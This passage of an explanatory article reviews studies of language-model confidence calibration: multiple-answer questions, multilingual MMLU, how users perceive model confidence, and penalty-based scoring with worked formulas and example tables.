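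*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 12,000 factual questions that have one, two, four or six right answers. Questions with more right answers have similar subjects and wording to those with fewer, but might, for example, ask for a winner of the same award over a longer period. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

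| Right answers | Accuracy | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 94.7% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 93.1% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

Agreement was only 3 points higher than accuracy on questions with one right answer, but 26 points lower on questions with six. Stated confidence was far too high throughout and fell slightly as the questions became easier. Agreement dropped by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but by only 6 for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model could produce more of the right answers and alternated between them.

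The researchers reduced the problem by adding the probabilities of several likely answers instead of using only one. This works if the likely answers are mostly right. A model that splits its probability between two false answers would also get a high total, so the method could hide real uncertainty.

### Other languages

A model can be well calibrated on MMLU in English and poorly calibrated on the same questions in another language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight families on a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages. They included eight solved examples in the question's language in each prompt and used the probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence.

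Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. Qwen3, which its developers had trained on text in 119 languages, had a much smaller gap, at 12.1% and 13.7%. Only Olmo3 had a higher ECE in English (28.7%) than in the other languages (27.2%). All eight models had a lower average AUROC outside English, so their confidence was also less useful for finding errors.

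Llama 3's accuracy in Chinese was 23.1%, below chance, although it scored 51.3% in French. The low score may reflect a problem with the prompt or scoring rather than with the model's Chinese, but excluding Chinese only lowers the average ECE to about 22%. In Yoruba, Llama 3 was fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of just 8.2%, because its average confidence was low and its accuracy was 27.4%, close to chance.

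The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could improve the models' calibration by reading confidence from a slightly earlier stage of the computation. They suspect that the last stage is adapted mainly to English. Larger models trained on more languages may have a smaller gap, but we can't confirm that from an English MMLU score.

### What users believe about an answer

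A model's well-calibrated internal confidence helps a user only if it comes across in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* measured how well it comes across on MMLU questions, using GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, models from 2022 and 2023. About 80 American participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

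Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates had a much higher calibration error than the models' own probabilities and were also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUROC of model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The choice of questions partly explains the size of the overconfidence. The researchers selected 350 questions for each model to cover the full range of its confidence, which reduced accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. A participant who expected the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. The selection doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends on the order of the estimates and not their level.

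In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", as they should. They trusted it more if the explanation was long, but the extra text did not help them recognise errors. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

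The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so even when they correctly suspected a mistake, they usually couldn't correct it.

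Current models explain their answers differently, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the problem remains for any model that writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, and no test based only on a model's probabilities can detect it.

### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Another approach is to change how tests such as MMLU are scored. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because developers optimise them for tests that count only right answers. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

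They propose giving one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions should also state how sure the model needs to be before it answers. To find the right penalty, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *c* points. The expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). To make this threshold equal to a chosen confidence *t*, the penalty has to be

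*c* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 75% likely to be right then earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as "I don't know". Answers with a higher chance of being right gain points on average, and those with a lower chance lose points. With a threshold of 25%, the penalty is a third of a point, so blind guessing on a four-option test earns zero on average.

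For example, the two hypothetical models from the beginning both get 70 of 100 questions right. Model A is always 70% confident, while Model B is 90% confident in 60 answers and 40% confident in the other 40. Each answers only if its confidence is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Penalty | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 36 |
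| 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 50% or 75%, Model B benefits from withholding answers it is likely to get wrong. At 90%, neither model's confidence is high enough for it to gain anything.

The table also illustrates the objection that the ranking depends on the threshold, and no single threshold suits every use. Someone looking for ideas may welcome an answer that is 40% likely to be right, while a doctor may need 99%. Stating the threshold in the instructions makes the rule fair to the model, but whoever runs the test still has to choose it. A single threshold also ignores most of the information in a model's confidence, because confidence levels of 76% and 99% lead to the same decision.

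Averaging over all thresholds solves both problems. First multiply each score by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one costs *t*. This doesn't change when it pays to answer. If a model states a confidence *q* and answers whenever *q* is above the threshold, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

*qy* − *q*²/2 = ½ [*y* − (*q* − *y*)²],

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is half of the reward with a Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training. A test that asks for a number and applies this formula therefore measures a model's choices at every threshold at once. The advantage of the simpler rule is that it rewards what a user would see, namely whether the model answers or holds back.

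Penalties also make faulty answer keys distort scores more. Consider a model that knows every answer and is always sure, but is marked wrong on half of MMLU's faulty questions. Its accuracy would be about 97%. With a penalty of 9, it would score only 68 out of 100, and it could improve by refusing to answer questions whose keys it expected to be wrong. MMLU would need a corrected answer key before anyone could use it this way with a high threshold.

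It's also unclear whether the lesson would carry over to normal use. A model could learn to say "I don't know" when the instructions mention a penalty and keep guessing when they don't. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar lack of transfer between two ways of expressing confidence.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop rewarding guesses, rather than relying on separate tests of honesty, because developers compete on the main scores. Publishing calibration error alongside accuracy may not be enough. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs describes calibration error as important but ranks models by accuracy, so guessing still can't lower a model's rank.
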